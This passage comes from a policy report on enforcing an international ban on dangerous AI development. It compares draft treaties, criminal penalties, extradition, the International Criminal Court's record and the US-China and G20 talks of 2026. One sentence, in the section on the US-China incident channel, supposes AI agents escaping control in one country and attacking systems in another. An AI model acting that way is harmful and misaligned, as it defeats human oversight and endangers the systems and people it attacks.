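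MIRI's later draft, for the United States and China, keeps the duty to penalise researchers. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that the penalties may need to be severe, and cites the prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It also suggests paying researchers to do other work. An international centre set up in 1994 did this for Soviet nuclear scientists, so that they wouldn't sell their skills to anyone seeking nuclear weapons.

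This draft helps with work that crosses borders. Its example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to run chips in a third. If there were only national bans, each government might say that the crime happened somewhere else, but the draft would require each to stop the part on its own territory. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers, which might help an engineer who wanted to report a secret government project.

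However, the later draft is weaker on inspections. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the treaty's executive council could order an inspection of a suspicious site, but the later draft requires consensus. If the United States and China both sit on the council, either could presumably block an inspection of itself.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter treaty with the same limit of 10^24 operations. The treaty explicitly covers military as well as civilian projects. Members would have to report anyone they suspected of developing highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council. But they would only have to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the ban, so they could choose licences and fines over criminal charges. The Security Council can't try suspects, but it could freeze their assets or ban them from travelling, unless one of its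 five permanent members vetoed this.

Other proposals leave out punishment almost entirely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends audits of developers above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause would stop a dangerous project sooner than a trial could, if the developer obeyed.

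A few draft treaties do require criminal laws. In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group, held a competition for students to write a treaty that included national laws against developing AGI or superintelligence. The group reported 43 entries, and the winning team was Neil Arven Tiozon, Jayson Corregidor and Anna Czarina Lee. The organisers also wanted a ban on training models with more than 500 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had three times as many, so a criminal law based on that figure could have applied to students and hobbyists.

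Article 6 of another draft moratorium treaty, circulated online, would require members to criminalize developing AGI or helping anyone else develop it. This would largely solve the problem of dual criminality. If the host country in the earlier example had joined, it would have the same crime as the United States, and its courts could extradite the 120 Americans. The treaty would work better if it also required members to prosecute any suspect they refused to extradite, including their own citizens. But members would need to agree on what AGI is. If one country's courts thought it already existed and another's thought it was decades away, the two countries wouldn't really have the same crime.

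### Borrowing from the International Criminal Court

If governments can't trust each other to prosecute, they could give the job to an international body. The International Criminal Court is the leading example of such a body that enforces obligations on individuals. Pearce's *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* argues that anyone designing an AI treaty should study the court, because nuclear and chemical inspectors mostly deal with states, whereas an AI moratorium would mainly have to control companies and researchers.

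He would borrow two things from it. The first is complementarity, the rule that the court acts only where national courts are unwilling or unable to. If the United States properly prosecuted the executive who had moved her company abroad, an international AI body would leave the case alone, but it could take over if no country did. Governments might find this easier to accept than a court that always came first, and the rule would give them a reason to prosecute their own people.

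Pearce would also copy the court's rules on cooperation. Member states must arrest suspects, hand them over and help to collect evidence. They can't refuse to surrender their own citizens, or people whose conduct isn't a crime under their own law. He thinks this matters for AI because the data centre, the developers and the company responsible may all be in different countries. The same problem hampered the prosecution of A. Q. Khan's associates.

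Pearce also worries about what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company could break the moratorium in one country and profit from the resulting model in another. No single regulator can check what a company does everywhere, so he wants some international oversight. Member countries could address part of the problem without a criminal court by refusing to let the company sell the model in their markets.

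Pearce has serious reservations about using an international criminal court. The court tries only people, while he expects AI rules to target mainly companies. The crimes it already tries, such as genocide, may seem far more wicked than training too large a model. He thinks states are unlikely, for political reasons, to let such a court deal with AI development at all, and his own suggestion is closer to the fines in the European Union's AI Act. He also assumes throughout that governments have already agreed to a treaty, which he calls a major political hurdle.

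Complementarity is also weak when a state sponsors the project, because a state that is unwilling to prosecute for that reason will also be unwilling to hand over the suspect. The court is slow compared with a training run, which takes months. It convicted its first defendant, the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, six years after he arrived in The Hague in March 2006.

### The court's record

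The International Criminal Court opened in July 2002. By the end of 2025 it had convicted nine people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, not counting one man whose conviction the appeal judges overturned. All nine were from African countries, and most had led or belonged to armed groups. The court had issued about 60 public arrest warrants, and roughly 30 of the suspects were still free.

The International Criminal Court has no police of its own, so it depends on its members to make arrests, and they often don't. In 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He visited Mongolia, a member, in September 2024 and was not arrested. Hungary, also a member, welcomed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025, five months after the court issued a warrant for him. In January 2025 Italy arrested a Libyan prison commander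 wanted by the court, then released him and flew him back to Libya on a government plane.

The International Criminal Court's greatest recent success, the arrest of Rodrigo Duterte, resulted from a change in domestic politics. As president of the Philippines, Duterte withdrew the country from the court in 2019 while its prosecutor was examining killings in his war on drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over killings committed before the withdrawal. After Duterte's family fell out with his successor, Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague. Even a former head of state can therefore be arrested years after the alleged crimes. An AI executive sheltered by a friendly government could likewise lose that protection if domestic politics changed.

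About 125 states are members of the International Criminal Court. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019. Hungary announced its withdrawal during a visit by Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso announced theirs in September 2025. South Africa and Gambia gave notice in 2016 but then decided to stay.

The United States, China and India have never been members of the International Criminal Court. The court can still try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, which the United States strongly resists. The US government has persuaded around 100 governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court. During 2025 it imposed sanctions on eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors over investigations that involved Americans and Israelis. The sanctions cut the officials off from American banks and companies,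 and made everyday tasks such as using a credit card difficult.

Adding an AI crime to the court's list would take the support of two-thirds of its members. Even then, the court couldn't try AI crimes committed in a member country that had rejected the change, or by that country's citizens. If Britain accepted the change, the court could try an American for building a banned model in London, but not for building it in San Francisco.

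### Four arrangements

The options differ mainly in whom they reach and who has to act.

| Arrangement | Whom it reaches | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| National crimes only | People in that country, and its citizens abroad if it can get them back | Its own police and courts | The project moves abroad, or the government runs it |
| Treaty only | Governments | Inspectors and the other members | A member cheats or leaves, or doesn't control its companies |
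| Treaty requiring national crimes | Governments, and private individuals in every member state | Each member's police and courts, with extradition between them | Members pass weak laws or protect favoured suspects, and projects move to non-members |
| International court | Individuals, including leaders, where it has jurisdiction | The court, but national police have to make the arrests | Powerful states don't join, and members ignore warrants |

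A treaty that requires its members to criminalize dangerous AI work helps most with companies that would move abroad to avoid the law, because it leaves them fewer places to go. It helps less with government projects, where researchers may have official permission. The other members would then have to rely on inspections and on that government's promise to comply.

Getting countries to pass criminal laws is also easier than getting them to prosecute. Pakistan passed the export controls that the Security Council's Resolution 1540 required, but still protected A. Q. Khan. An AI treaty could also require members to report, for instance, how many licences they had refused and how many cases they had investigated. But these reports would not prove that a government was prosecuting its favourite company as readily as that company's rivals.

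Of the four arrangements, only an international court is designed to punish a leader who orders a banned project. It would probably be the slowest to set up, and the countries whose leaders are most likely to give that order are the least likely to accept the court.

### Where the talks stand in late 2026

Governments are far from adopting any of the three international arrangements. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI but is not binding. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it is mostly about human rights and democracy, and its parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

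The most important recent step came during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. These commitments do not limit what either country builds. But the channel might matter if another group of agents escaped in one country and attacked systems in the other, because the second government could otherwise mistake the incident for a deliberate attack.

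The United States and China use different names for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", a term President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". But in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the official American statement announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one an "AI Dialogue". Any later ban on superintelligence would have to make clear that it didn't cover every chatbot.

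On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a dialogue on AI between the US and China was under way (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government has announced a plan to criminalize AI development as part of it.

Britain wants something broader. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

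- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

None of these measures is a ban, and the announcement doesn't mention criminal penalties. The incident reports would help prosecutors in any country that later made it a crime to conceal an incident. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

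According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham's government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger rules at home. This makes some sense for Britain, since Google DeepMind could move work from London to California fairly easily. But if every country waits for the others, none will have a law to enforce when the talks end.

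Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the push for safer AI but needs the United States and China to take part. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the Manchester Compact. G20 declarations aren't legally binding. Even if every member signed the compact, no company or researcher would have to obey it until governments wrote it into their own laws.
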